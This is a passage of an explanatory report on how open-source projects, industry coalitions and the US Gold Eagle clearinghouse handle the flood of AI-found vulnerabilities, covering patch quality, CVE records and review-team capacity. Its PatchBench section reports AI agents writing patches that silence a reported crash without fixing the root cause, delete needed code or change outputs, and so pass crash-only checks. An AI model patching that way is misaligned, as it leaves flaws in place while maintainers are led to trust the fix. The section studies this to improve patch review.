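An ImageMagick maintainer told GitHub and Microsoft that reading and understanding a report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before work on a fix could start, and that the tested suggestions made the work much more efficient. A Netty maintainer said the difficult part is now fixing flaws, which depends on the maintainers' limited time. Both maintainers had agreed to take part, so they may be more enthusiastic than those who receive such reports without asking for them.

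Trail of Bits and OpenAI run a comparable project called Patch the Planet, which apparently produced the week-long study of curl in June. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 64 public pull requests at launch, some of which went beyond fixing individual flaws. For Python's website, for example, Trail of Bits engineers added an automatic check of the project's build scripts and repaired everything it flagged. By 24 August, Trail of Bits had counted 2,036 potential bugs, 1,357 of them confirmed. Projects had accepted 466 fixes and had yet to decide on another 213.

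The table compares these programmes. It also covers Zhang's reports to the Linux kernel, which came from the same Microsoft lab as the MDASH pilot. Those reports included eight working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

| Programme | Projects | Reports | Fixes | Fixes per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to 2 November | 680 | 5,087 | 629 | 12 |
| Patch the Planet, to 24 August | 70 | 2,036 | 466 | 23 |
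| MDASH pilot, to 15 November | 6 | 99 | 55 | 56 |
| MDASH on the Linux kernel, to 11 November | 1 | 59 | 38 | 64 |

Anthropic sent fewer than eight reports per project on average and the others sent more, so the number of reports per project does not explain Anthropic's low rate. Suggested fixes probably help, but the smaller programmes also chose their projects, and Patch the Planet includes ordinary bugs, which maintainers can fix in public. A fair test would be to send the same kinds of findings to similar projects, some with a patch and some without.

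### Akrites

The programmes above each check findings from one company or a small partnership. Akrites is an attempt to coordinate findings from many companies. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced it on 25 June with 19 founding members, counting Microsoft and GitHub as one. The members include the AI developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the banks Citi and JPMorganChase, and software companies such as IBM and Red Hat.

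Akrites has a shared security response team and a single procedure for confidential disclosure. The team is supposed to work with maintainers on fixes, so that maintainers don't get duplicate reports or conflicting patches from several companies. Each fix goes back to the original project "on maintainers' terms". If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will maintain it as a last resort.

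The members promised engineers, expertise and money, and Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund for open-source security, is providing the initial funding. The announcement didn't include amounts, staff numbers or targets. JPMorganChase's security chief, Pat Opet, wants to measure success by how many patches users install rather than how many are published. Akrites would find that standard hard to meet because it controls neither the projects nor the computers that run their software.

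### Athena

Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, had already started a similar coalition called Athena. It has more than two dozen members, including Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorganChase. According to BriefGlance's *Chainguard Launches Athena Coalition to Preempt Open Source Vulnerabilities with AI*, Athena had processed 20,000 findings from 500 projects by its launch and used AI to produce 2,000 patches, so that fixes would be ready before the flaws became public.

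That is an average of 40 findings and four patches per project. The first round of coordinated disclosures was still a month away, so most maintainers had presumably not yet judged the patches. Chainguard and its partners supply the coalition's resources, but the launch summary does not include a budget.

In November, Athena reported that it had confirmed more than a dozen flaws in a single project during a six-hour run with Mythos (The Hacker News, *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full*, 2026). Most of the flaws would let an attacker run code on a machine without logging in. If the project's maintainers could fix two a week, they would need at least six weeks to fix them all.

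### Gold Eagle

The US government set up its clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* explains that the order required the Treasury Department to establish it in consultation with other security officials. Companies take part voluntarily. The government is supposed to coordinate their scans, check the vulnerabilities they find and decide which patches are most urgent.

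The administration announced the launch on 14 July. Reports arrive through VINCE, an existing vulnerability-coordination platform that belongs to the same Carnegie Mellon institute as CERT/CC. Anyone can use it to report a flaw. A spokesman for the institute says in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that software will analyse and rank the reports before CERT/CC decides whether to coordinate a disclosure.

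*CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in August the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps run Gold Eagle, introduced a tool to find duplicates and help validate reports. By September, CISA was moving to a more automated platform called VINCE-NT, according to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026).

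The White House (2026) announced in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities, but did not say how many. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the clearinghouse with Anthropic's programme or work out how long reports wait. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote international standards on handling vulnerabilities, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should record a baseline now, because otherwise nobody will know whether Gold Eagle helped.

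Moussouris sees value in a clearinghouse that checks and merges reports before maintainers receive them, but doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts to do this. Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thinks the need for validation is already "a bit outdated" because companies have become much better at recognising false findings. He thinks the government would be more useful if it warned people about a flaw and told them what to do.

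### Too many clearinghouses

Every shared body promises fewer duplicates, but it can merge only the reports it receives. If five bodies find the same flaw, the maintainer still gets five reports, even if each body removes all its own duplicates. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) names five industry initiatives with overlapping aims, including Akrites, Athena, Lightwell (from IBM and Red Hat) and the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founders include Nvidia.

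Independent researchers will also keep reporting flaws directly to projects. Moussouris says coordinating scans "only works on the people inside the tent" and that a more realistic goal for Gold Eagle is to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's work.

The organisers say they intend to cooperate. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says the alliance builds on Akrites, and the Linux Foundation has promised to coordinate with governments. Lorenc expects the groups to develop a flowchart showing whom to tell about each vulnerability and in what order. In Sonatype's *The Rise of Collective Defense for Open Source*, an Akrites member argues that several organisations may now find the same flaw within minutes or hours, so working separately would create more noise and conflicting fixes.

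Shared membership should make this cooperation easier. Chainguard is a founding member of Akrites, and Cisco and JPMorganChase belong to both coalitions. But a common member does not automatically give one group access to another's confidential reports. The groups would have to exchange enough information to recognise duplicates, so more people would know about unrepaired flaws.

### A store of unrepaired flaws

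Moussouris calls a central collection of unpatched vulnerabilities "a juicy target for adversaries", who could learn of flaws in hundreds of projects by breaking into one database. Luta Security also points to a recent lapse at CISA, whose keys to Amazon's cloud services were in a public GitHub repository for six months.

However, large collections of vulnerability findings already exist outside the government. By Anthropic's count, 4,458 of the findings it had reported had no known patch in November, and it also held thousands of candidates that nobody had reviewed. A new clearinghouse would add another place where attackers might steal such information, but the existing collections would remain even if nobody built one.

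Akrites replies that confidentiality is central to its procedure. It has adopted the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that specify how widely recipients may share information. These labels discourage careless sharing but cannot prevent theft. Fixing flaws faster and deleting the sensitive details afterwards would help more, because the store would then hold fewer usable flaws at any one time. Corbet objects that secrecy itself may slow the fixes, which would leave more usable flaws in the store for a thief to take.

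### Trust in the government

Companies may hesitate to tell a government about flaws in their own products. Two weeks after Gold Eagle's launch, the law firm K&L Gates noted in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that the administration had not explained how companies could participate, who would see their information or how it would set priorities. The firm advised companies to weigh the legal risks before sharing anything. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that participation could be one of the programme's biggest problems.

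The legal protection for shared information was also temporary when the exchange launched. The exchange relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which shields companies from some liability, and Congress had renewed the act only until the end of September. The administration wanted a ten-year renewal, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Critics also question the Treasury's role. Moussouris says researchers have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and CISA but have no such relationship with the Treasury. One argument for involving the Treasury is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, sees no need for a new government body. He would prefer to restore CISA's staff and partnerships, which the administration had cut.

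Before the launch, the Internet Governance Project objected in *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) that state-run clearinghouses could let governments see into companies' AI models and let favoured companies influence regulation. It recommended leaving disclosure decentralised and cited Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example to follow. But decentralised reporting produced the duplicates on the Linux kernel's list, and Glasswing was open only to selected organisations.

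In GovCIO's article, a supporter of Gold Eagle answers that it lets everyone learn what AI is finding in software, including organisations that could not find it themselves. The number of reports companies send should show whether they accept that bargain, which is another reason for the government to publish that number.

### Grants and control

Companies that build the models are also paying for some of the help. The Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) (*Linux Foundation Announces $12.5 Million in Grant Funding from Leading Organizations to Advance Open Source Security*). Amazon's cloud division, AWS, contributed $2.5 million of it, according to OpenSSF. GitHub's fund added $5.5 million, partly in credits for Microsoft's cloud services, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’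 reports*.

Contrast Security's estimate of review costs implies a rate of about $72 an hour. At that rate, $12.5 million would pay for roughly 174,000 hours of work. That is about 250 hours for each of the 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws, or a little over six weeks for one full-time reviewer. This would substantially help a small project, but it is a single grant, and the reports keep coming. The money also supports tools and training, so not all of it will pay for review.

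Kroah-Hartman, quoted by ITPro, thinks "grant funding alone" will not solve the problem. He says OpenSSF has people who can help overworked maintainers sort the reports. A project with money still has to find reviewers who know its code, and its existing maintainers have to train them.

This arrangement gives the AI companies considerable influence. Anthropic decides which projects to scan and how many outside reviewers to pay, so it could reduce its backlog by scanning fewer projects or paying more reviewers. Several AI companies are also members of Akrites, where they can help shape the procedure for handling findings from their own models. Banks and other members might learn about flaws before the public does, depending on how Akrites shares its patches.

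AWS replies on its open-source blog that the models finding the flaws can also help fix them, and that no company can solve the problem alone. Akrites promises that maintainers will stay in control of their projects. Rebecca Rumbul heads the Rust Foundation, which is a member of Akrites. She welcomed the prospect of paid, full-time support after years in which companies had taken maintainers' goodwill for granted.

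It seems fair for the companies that create the extra work to pay for it, and refusing their money would not stop other people from using the same models. But maintainers risk coming to depend on support that a sponsor can withdraw, as Node.js depended on the Internet Bug Bounty.

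## From confirmed flaw to installed fix

After a project confirms a flaw, somebody has to write a patch and somebody else should review it. The project then publishes a release and an advisory, and users have to install the new version. Agents can now write patches as well as reports, but maintainers have to check the patches too. Each published vulnerability also creates work for people far outside the project.

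### FFmpeg and Google

In August 2025, Google announced that its AI bug finder, Big Sleep, had found about 20 vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including the video library FFmpeg. One flaw it reported to FFmpeg was in the decoder for a LucasArts video format and affected the first 10 to 20 frames of a 1995 game, *Rebel Assault II*. FFmpeg's developers fixed it, but in late October they complained that trillion-dollar corporations were running AI on "people's hobby code" and leaving volunteers to fix the flaws. They called the reports "CVE slop", according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*.

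FFmpeg's developers objected more to the lack of patches than to the search itself. PiunikaWeb's *Google vs FFmpeg open source Big Sleep AI bugs* (2025) explains that Google announced its reports early and set its usual 90-day deadline, but sent no fixes. Most of the flaws were of low or medium severity.

On 8 August 2025, FFmpeg already had a backlog of 17 open security vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, and several of them already had fixes. A developer who signs as Michael (2025) gave the count in *fuzzer and security issues* and wrote that the continuous stream of security issues was one reason version 8.0 was late.

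Google's defenders answered that FFmpeg is part of browsers, phones and streaming services, so its developers are responsible for its security whether or not anyone pays them. They also argued that attackers with similar AI tools would soon find the same flaws. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard thought publishing vulnerabilities served the public even if it temporarily gave maintainers more work, according to TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*.

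A flaw in the decoder for an old game's format may still be serious. If a program has the decoder enabled, an attacker may be able to send it a malicious file in that format, even if the user has never heard of the game. This is a reason to report the flaw, and FFmpeg's developers did not dispute that. But it doesn't explain why a company with Google's resources could not have included a patch.

FFmpeg reacted very differently in April 2026, when Anthropic sent working patches for the 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview had found. PiunikaWeb's *FFmpeg thanks Claude Mythos 16 year bug fix* (2026) reported that FFmpeg publicly thanked Anthropic. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw.

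### Asking the finder for a patch

Linus Torvalds made a similar request when he advised people who report kernel flaws to write a patch too. He objected to "drive-by" reports from people who did not understand them, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports...*.

The kernel's developers were already turning this into written guidance. In *Documentation: security-bugs*, a draft dated 3 May, Tarreau (2026) told reporters to have their AI tool propose a fix and to test it before reporting the problem. He thought many of these tools were better at writing code than at evaluating it. He added that if nobody can test the fix because it requires rare hardware or a network protocol that hardly anyone still uses, the problem is probably not a security bug. A fix should also name the earlier change that introduced the mistake, so that maintainers spend less time working out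 which versions are affected.

The finder is often well placed to write the first version of a patch. An agent that has just demonstrated a flaw already has the code, a working copy of the program and a reproducer to test the patch against. But only the maintainers can decide whether a patch belongs in the project, and they will have to maintain the new code after the finder has moved on. A finder should not delay a serious report until a patch is ready, since users would stay exposed in the meantime.

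### Stopping the crash without fixing the flaw

A patch can make a reproducer fail without fixing the underlying mistake. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. mruby's compiler turns a program into simpler instructions, which its virtual machine runs. If a function call has 15 or more arguments (the values passed to the function), the compiler is supposed to pack them into a single list. The virtual machine counts the arguments to decide whether to expect a list.

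The compiler contained a wrong number, so it did not pack the arguments in some calls that had 15 of them. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it should not have. AddressSanitizer reported the crash in the virtual machine, although the mistake was in the compiler.

mruby's developers corrected the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, to make sure that the value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but other functions that read arguments had no such check and could still crash in the same way. If the first argument happened to be a real list, the new check let it through, and the program silently used the wrong arguments. A maintainer who only ran the reproducer would have seen a successful fix.

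### Patches in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge strongly encouraged teams to write patches. A correct patch earned three to six points, while an input that triggered a flaw earned only one or two. The organisers based the scores on how much developer time each contribution would save, according to a 2026 study of the contest titled *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), which is separate from the *SoK* paper that measured Chrome's repair times.

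The winning system, Atlantis, found 43 of the planted vulnerabilities and produced plausible patches for 42. The organisers counted 31 correct patches, according to the developers' account, *ATLANTIS* (2025). *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that automated tests were not enough to identify the correct patches, so the organisers also checked submissions by hand after the contest.

Some of the other systems were much less accurate. Only 31.7% of the patches from the third-placed team, Theori, counted as accurate, and 23.3% of those from the fourth, Fuzzing Brain. Most of these errors came from bursts of invalid submissions on a few tasks. For a maintainer, a burst of bad patches to one project would be worse than the same number spread over many.

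The researchers also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on all 63 planted vulnerabilities. Given an input that triggered each flaw, it patched 33 correctly. The model fees came to $119.53, and checking the patches took a person-week of expert time. At the $72 an hour implied by Contrast Security's estimate, a 40-hour week costs $2,880, about 24 times as much as generating the patches. The imbalance resembles the one between scanning for flaws and reviewing the findings, although the study's checks were unusually careful and the agent dates from August 2025.

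### Newer agents and stricter tests

Shen and colleagues tested 11 newer combinations of agents and models on 213 vulnerabilities in 32 C and C++ projects. Each agent received the source code, an input that caused a crash and the tools to build the program. The researchers then ran each patched program on other inputs that trigger the original flaw, compared its output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version, and ran the project's own tests. A task counted as solved only if the patch passed every check.

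| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops related crashes too | Solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| RoboDuck (Theori's system) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, solved the most tasks. But if it had sent maintainers every patch that stopped the original crash, about 39% would have been wrong. In half of these failures, Codex added a check near the crash that did not cover other ways of triggering the flaw, as in the mruby example.

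Other agents removed or changed something users need. The agent Buttercup removed an overflow in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, by deleting the entire block of code that extracts details of encrypted connections. In assimp, a library for 3D models, Claude Code stopped an overflow by rewriting a loop, but the program then returned the wrong number of faces for a model. These patches would pass a test that only checks for crashes.

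Raising the spending limit for Codex from $5 to $25 per task increased the share of tasks it solved only from 59.2% to 61.5%. In the main test, 67 of the tasks went unsolved by all 11 agents.

These failure rates are probably higher than maintainers would see on an ordinary selection of flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose proper fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. The agents also ran at medium reasoning effort, and newer models may do better. But results on older tests may be too good, because models can remember published fixes. In one such test, an average of 25% of the agents' patches were extremely similar to those developers had written years before. To prevent this, the researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the code and altered the surrounding lines.

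The strict comparison of outputs could reject a good patch just because it behaves differently from the reference. The researchers examined all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that every one was wrong.

curl's experience with OSS Scanner fits these results. Many of the 45 reports in the November batch came with a suggested patch. Stenberg wrote that some were almost exactly what the code needed, but that more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. One report had the problem backwards. It urged curl to replace correct code with a version that would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

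### When a suggested patch saves time

Even an imperfect patch can help a reviewer, because it shows which lines the finder thinks are wrong. In his guide for reporters, published with *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg writes that a patch usually helps the team understand the issue, and that getting 80% of the way is still valuable. But someone then has to review the patch as well as the report, and check whether the patch removes the cause of the flaw, whether it changes anything users rely on and whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere.

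Suppose a maintainer would need *w* hours to write a fix and *r* hours to review a suggested one, and that the suggestion is right with probability *p*. If it is wrong, the maintainer throws it away and starts again. The suggestion saves time on average if

*r* < *pw*

If a suggested patch has a 60% chance of being right and takes half an hour to review, it saves the maintainer an average of 42 minutes on a fix that would take two hours to write. On a fix that would take only half an hour to write, it adds an average of 12 minutes. These figures leave out any help the maintainer gets from a wrong patch, and the harm if the maintainer doesn't notice that it is wrong.

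In his October slides, Stenberg says that assessing a report to curl takes hours to days, but that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. The project merged more than 200 bug fixes in a little over three weeks that autumn. For curl, then, a patch probably helps most by making the assessment easier. Even quick fixes take time when there are many of them, though. Of the 45 OSS Scanner reports, 41 described a real problem of some kind, and 11 of those were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg wrote about them.

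A sender can do part of the patch review too. On 29 July 2026, nine months after FFmpeg's complaint, Google announced that OSS-Fuzz would attach AI-written patches to its reports of memory errors in C and C++ projects. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), Google's agent CodeMender looks for the root cause and writes a patch. The system then checks that the program still builds, that the crash is gone and that the project's tests still pass. It sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code.

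Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI-written patches have taken up more of maintainers' time than they saved. Google's engineers therefore review each proposed patch, at least while the service is in beta. In October 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) similarly reported that people were checking every CodeMender patch before submission. If Google drops this step, maintainers will depend much more on the automated checks. Many of the wrong patches in Shen and colleagues' study passed similar checks.

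Those researchers could compare each patch with a correct repair, but a maintainer dealing with a new flaw has none. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the program's output on harmless inputs before and after the patch. An unexpected difference would reveal the deleted code in nDPI, for instance. The comparison could miss a patch like the one for mruby, because the unpatched program already mishandled some inputs that didn't crash it.

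### The cost of a CVE record

When a vulnerability is confirmed and fixed, curl's team also writes an advisory, which must explain how someone could trigger the flaw, what harm could follow and exactly which versions are affected. The team publishes the advisory and the full CVE record on the day of the release, and security tools worldwide then pick up the record.

If 10,000 organisations each spent 15 minutes on a record, for example, they would spend 2,500 hours in total. At that rate, the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed by November would take them about 200,000 hours. The number of organisations and the minutes per record are invented, and the totals overstate the time needed by anyone who simply installs each new release, since one update can fix many flaws.

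Not issuing a record also has drawbacks. curl fixes minor problems whether or not it issues a record, so people who install the newest version get the fix. But Linux distributions that keep an older version may overlook a fix that nobody has described as security-related. The team also can't be certain that a flaw it considers harmless is harmless for everyone.

### The leading-dot dispute

The argument over host names that begin with a dot shows how much effort even a rejected record can take. A wildcard certificate for `*.example.com` covers names such as `www.example.com`. It should not cover `.example.com`, but a function in curl accepted that name when curl used certain encryption libraries.

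The internet's naming system does not allow such names, so the user's computer would have to get the address from somewhere else, such as a local file. A malicious server could redirect curl to such a name, but an attacker with access to the computer would normally still have to add the address.

The reporter appealed to MITRE on 10 February 2026, starting the first such dispute since curl became a CNA. Stenberg explained why the team had decided against a CVE record and linked to the original discussion. MITRE asked twice more, and he sent nearly the same answer each time. His remark that this "seems like a great system" appears to be sarcastic criticism of the process.

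MITRE ruled against a record on 24 June, after 134 days. It agreed with curl that an attacker would need local access and special privileges, and its decision was final.

curl won, and answering three messages was not a great deal of work. But because reporters can appeal, the team cannot simply ignore minor reports, and it has to be able to defend each rejection months later. One dispute in several years is not many. The team has since become stricter about what it accepts, though, which gives more reporters a reason to appeal.

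The right to appeal also protects users, because a project that assigns its own identifiers could otherwise hide embarrassing flaws by declaring them harmless. curl became a CNA partly to stop other people from issuing what Stenberg calls "bogus CVEs", and the appeals process limits the control it gained.

### More records at once

By early May 2026, curl had published 188 CVE records in its history. Its June release added 18, according to Stenberg (2026) in *Daniel's week*, his mail of 26 June. Curl fixed another nine vulnerabilities in September and 22 in October, for a total of 49 in less than four months, or about a quarter of the 188 published before.

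Even after the June release, half of curl's known flaws had been in the code for more than six years when they were reported, and the average was over eight years. Old flaws make more work for distributions, because they are likely to affect several of the older versions that the distributions still support. A company can get all 22 fixes by installing the October release, but a distribution that keeps an older curl has to work out which of the 22 apply to that version and adapt each of those fixes.

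Large software makers were also fixing more flaws. Stenberg's October slides list 127 security fixes in Chrome in spring 2026, up from 30, and at least 52 from Apple, up from 20. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, Oracle fixed at least 450, and Microsoft fixed 167, close to its record. These figures can't be used to rank the companies, which count flaws and schedule updates differently, and AI did not necessarily find all the flaws. But an organisation that uses software from several of these companies has to deal with all their updates and those for its open-source components.

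### Installing the fix

Google calls the delay between a project's fix and its arrival on users' devices the "upstream patch gap". During this gap, attackers can study the public fix while many users are still running the old version. Google gave the gap as its reason for announcing reports early, the practice that angered FFmpeg's developers. Companies that build FFmpeg into their products can prepare to pass on a fix if they know it is coming.

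Vendors need time to fix the flaw before this gap begins. Shen and colleagues cite Project Zero's finding that fixes took vendors an average of 52 days in 2021.

AI companies have begun to fund this part of the process. In August 2026, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly for patching known vulnerabilities in widely used projects and automating that work. The credits can only be spent on using Anthropic's models. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) points out that this mainly helps projects that already have people to run the models. Anthropic's code scanner also requires a person to review and approve every suggested patch.

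Installing updates faster also has risks. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, the Associated Press (2026) described failures between 11 and 17 November at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. In the same week, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, and a hurried patch can itself cause a failure.

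The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to patching flaws that AI had found. There was no evidence that that week's outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI did not cause its own outage. The NSA outage is a single official example, so it doesn't show how common such patching failures are.

An organisation therefore has to weigh the chance of an attack against the chance that an update breaks something. Waiting is usually the greater danger when attackers are already using a severe flaw. If a flaw requires a strange combination of options, testing the fix for a few days may be safer than installing it at once. Telling these cases apart requires an accurate severity rating, but published ratings can differ as widely as they did for curl's .netrc flaw.

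### The Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has set deadlines for reporting vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. It applies mainly to manufacturers, meaning companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. A manufacturer that learns of such a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents that affect their products.

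The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use. TNW reports that these stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, report actively exploited vulnerabilities and cooperate with the authorities, but are exempt from penalties. A volunteer who maintains a project without selling it is neither a manufacturer nor a steward.

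Most flaws that AI agents report do not trigger these deadlines, because nobody is known to be exploiting them. But the rules could still add to maintainers' work. If attackers exploited a flaw in curl, every manufacturer that had built curl into an affected product and knew about the attacks would have to notify the authorities within a day. Many of those companies would probably turn to curl's seven reviewers at the same time for an explanation and a fix.

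## How review capacity keeps up with the flow of reports, or fails to

curl's seven reviewers have a limited number of hours for reports, whoever sends them. If the reports need more hours than the team has, some will wait. Simple arithmetic shows when a backlog is temporary and when it will keep growing.

### The workload of a review team

A team's workload depends on how many reports arrive and how long each type takes:

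*W* = *n*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here *W* is the workload in hours per month, each *n* is the monthly number of reports of one type, and each *h* is the average time the whole team spends on a report of that type. If the team has *C* hours a month and *W* exceeds *C*, the backlog keeps growing by *W* − *C* hours every month unless the flow of reports, the time per report or the team's hours change.

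Suppose a project used to receive 20 reports a month, most of them false, and now receives 40, most of them accurate. The new mix of reports is close to curl's in 2026, but all the hours in the table are assumptions.

| Type of report | Hours to judge | Hours to fix and publish | Reports before | Reports now | Workload before | Workload now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.5 | 0 | 15 | 8 | 22.5 | 12 |
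| Duplicate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Ordinary bug | 2 | 2 | 3 | 17 | 12 | 68 |
| Vulnerability | 6 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 16 | 96 |
| Total | | | 20 | 40 | 51.5 | 185 |

The number of reports doubles, but the workload grows 3.6 times because the average report now takes 4.6 hours instead of 2.6, even though the team spends less time on false reports.

If the team has 120 hours a month for review, it had 68.5 hours to spare each month under the old flow and now falls another 65 hours behind every month. After a year, the backlog is 780 hours. Even if the old flow then returned, clearing the backlog would take more than 11 months.

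### Why waits grow before the team runs out of hours

Waiting times rise steeply while the team still has a few hours to spare. In a standard queueing model, the average wait before work starts on a report is

*s* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

where *s* is the average time a report takes and *ρ* is the load, *W* divided by *C*. The model treats the team as a single reviewer and assumes that reports arrive at random and vary widely in length.

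| Load | Average wait, as a multiple of the time a report takes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

When a review team's load rises from 90% to 95% of capacity, its work grows by about 6% but the wait more than doubles. Reviewers cannot save unused hours from a quiet week for a busy one, so they have to clear a sudden rush in the spare time that follows it. A team at 50% load has enough spare time to do this, but at 95% the next rush usually arrives before the team has caught up.

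Real reports can arrive in larger bursts than the model assumes. Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl its 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg entered them in the public tracker over several days to soften the impact on the team. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet analysed when he wrote about the batch.

The US standards agency, NIST, has had a similar problem on a much larger scale. Its National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. NIST (2026) reported that submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025. The agency processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear a backlog from early 2024.

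In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to process every vulnerability record. It now prioritizes records that meet certain criteria, and it moved the unprocessed records from before March into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score to records that already had one. These changes reduced NIST's workload, but security teams that relied on the details it provided now have to find them elsewhere or ask NIST for them.

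### What a $315 scan costs to review

Similarly, the $315 scan that Stenberg mentions in his October slides produced 3,560 findings that would cost about $128,000 to review. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* bases this estimate on an engineer who costs $150,000 a year, or about $72 an hour.

Contrast Security then tested whether AI could shorten such a list. When Claude checked 523 of its own findings, it confirmed 1.1% and marked 73% for further analysis. A panel of three models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI confirmed 14.9% and left 57% for further analysis. The table applies those rates to the full scan, although they might differ there.

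| Findings that engineers review | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,560 | $128,000 |
| All that Claude did not reject | 2,638 | $95,000 |
| All that the panel did not reject | 2,560 | $92,000 |
| Only those the scanner rated high severity | 1,000 | $36,000 |
| Only those the panel confirmed | 530 | $19,000 |

Most of the cost comes from findings the models could not decide on. Engineers who read only the confirmed findings would save about 85% of the money but leave some 2,000 undecided ones unread, along with any real flaws among them. The company's engineers judged half of the findings that remained after the panel's review to be false.

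A more careful scan would produce fewer findings to review. Contrast Security estimated that scanning the same program with specialised agents would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in model fees, or $65,000 to $150,000 with review included, which implies $22,000 to $43,000 for review. A company that pays for both would save little overall, but an open-source project that pays only for review would see its cost fall by about two-thirds or more. These estimates come from a partial scan, and Contrast Security sells a different approach to security.

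### Comparing the remedies

The table applies several remedies to the earlier example, in which a team of seven has 120 hours and needs 185. Each new reviewer adds as many hours as an existing one. In the last row, the team spends half an hour sorting each report and then 16 hours on each of the four that look severe.

| Remedy | Hours needed | Hours available | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 185 | 120 | 154% |
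| Block every false report and duplicate | 164 | 120 | 137% |
| Treat four of the six vulnerabilities as ordinary bugs | 153 | 120 | 128% |
| Add two reviewers | 185 | 154 | 120% |
| Halve the time spent judging each report | 139.5 | 120 | 116% |
| Block false reports and duplicates, judge faster and add two reviewers | 129 | 154 | 84% |
| Handle only reports that look severe | 84 | 120 | 70% |

Entry rules work well for the old flow of reports, in which false reports took 44% of the team's hours. In the new flow, false reports and duplicates together take only 11%, so the team would still be badly overloaded even if a filter removed all of them.

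The third row resembles curl's decision to raise its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities. The team still has to judge and fix each flaw, but it doesn't have to write an advisory or create a CVE record.

Handling only severe flaws is the one measure in the table that is enough on its own. But it would leave at least 19 of the 23 real problems unfixed, and reporters could still appeal for CVE records.

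Combining three remedies brings the load down to 84% of capacity, but the average report would still wait about five times as long as it takes to handle. A 20% rise in reports would then use up all the spare hours. Reports to curl doubled within a year, so a project that gets its workload under control may soon have to do so again.

### Why new reviewers are slow to help

New reviewers take up their overloaded colleagues' time while they learn. Suppose each newcomer initially needs ten hours of a colleague's time a month and completes five hours of useful work. Two newcomers would then reduce the team's monthly capacity from 120 hours to 110, and the backlog would grow faster until they completed as many hours of work as they took from their colleagues.

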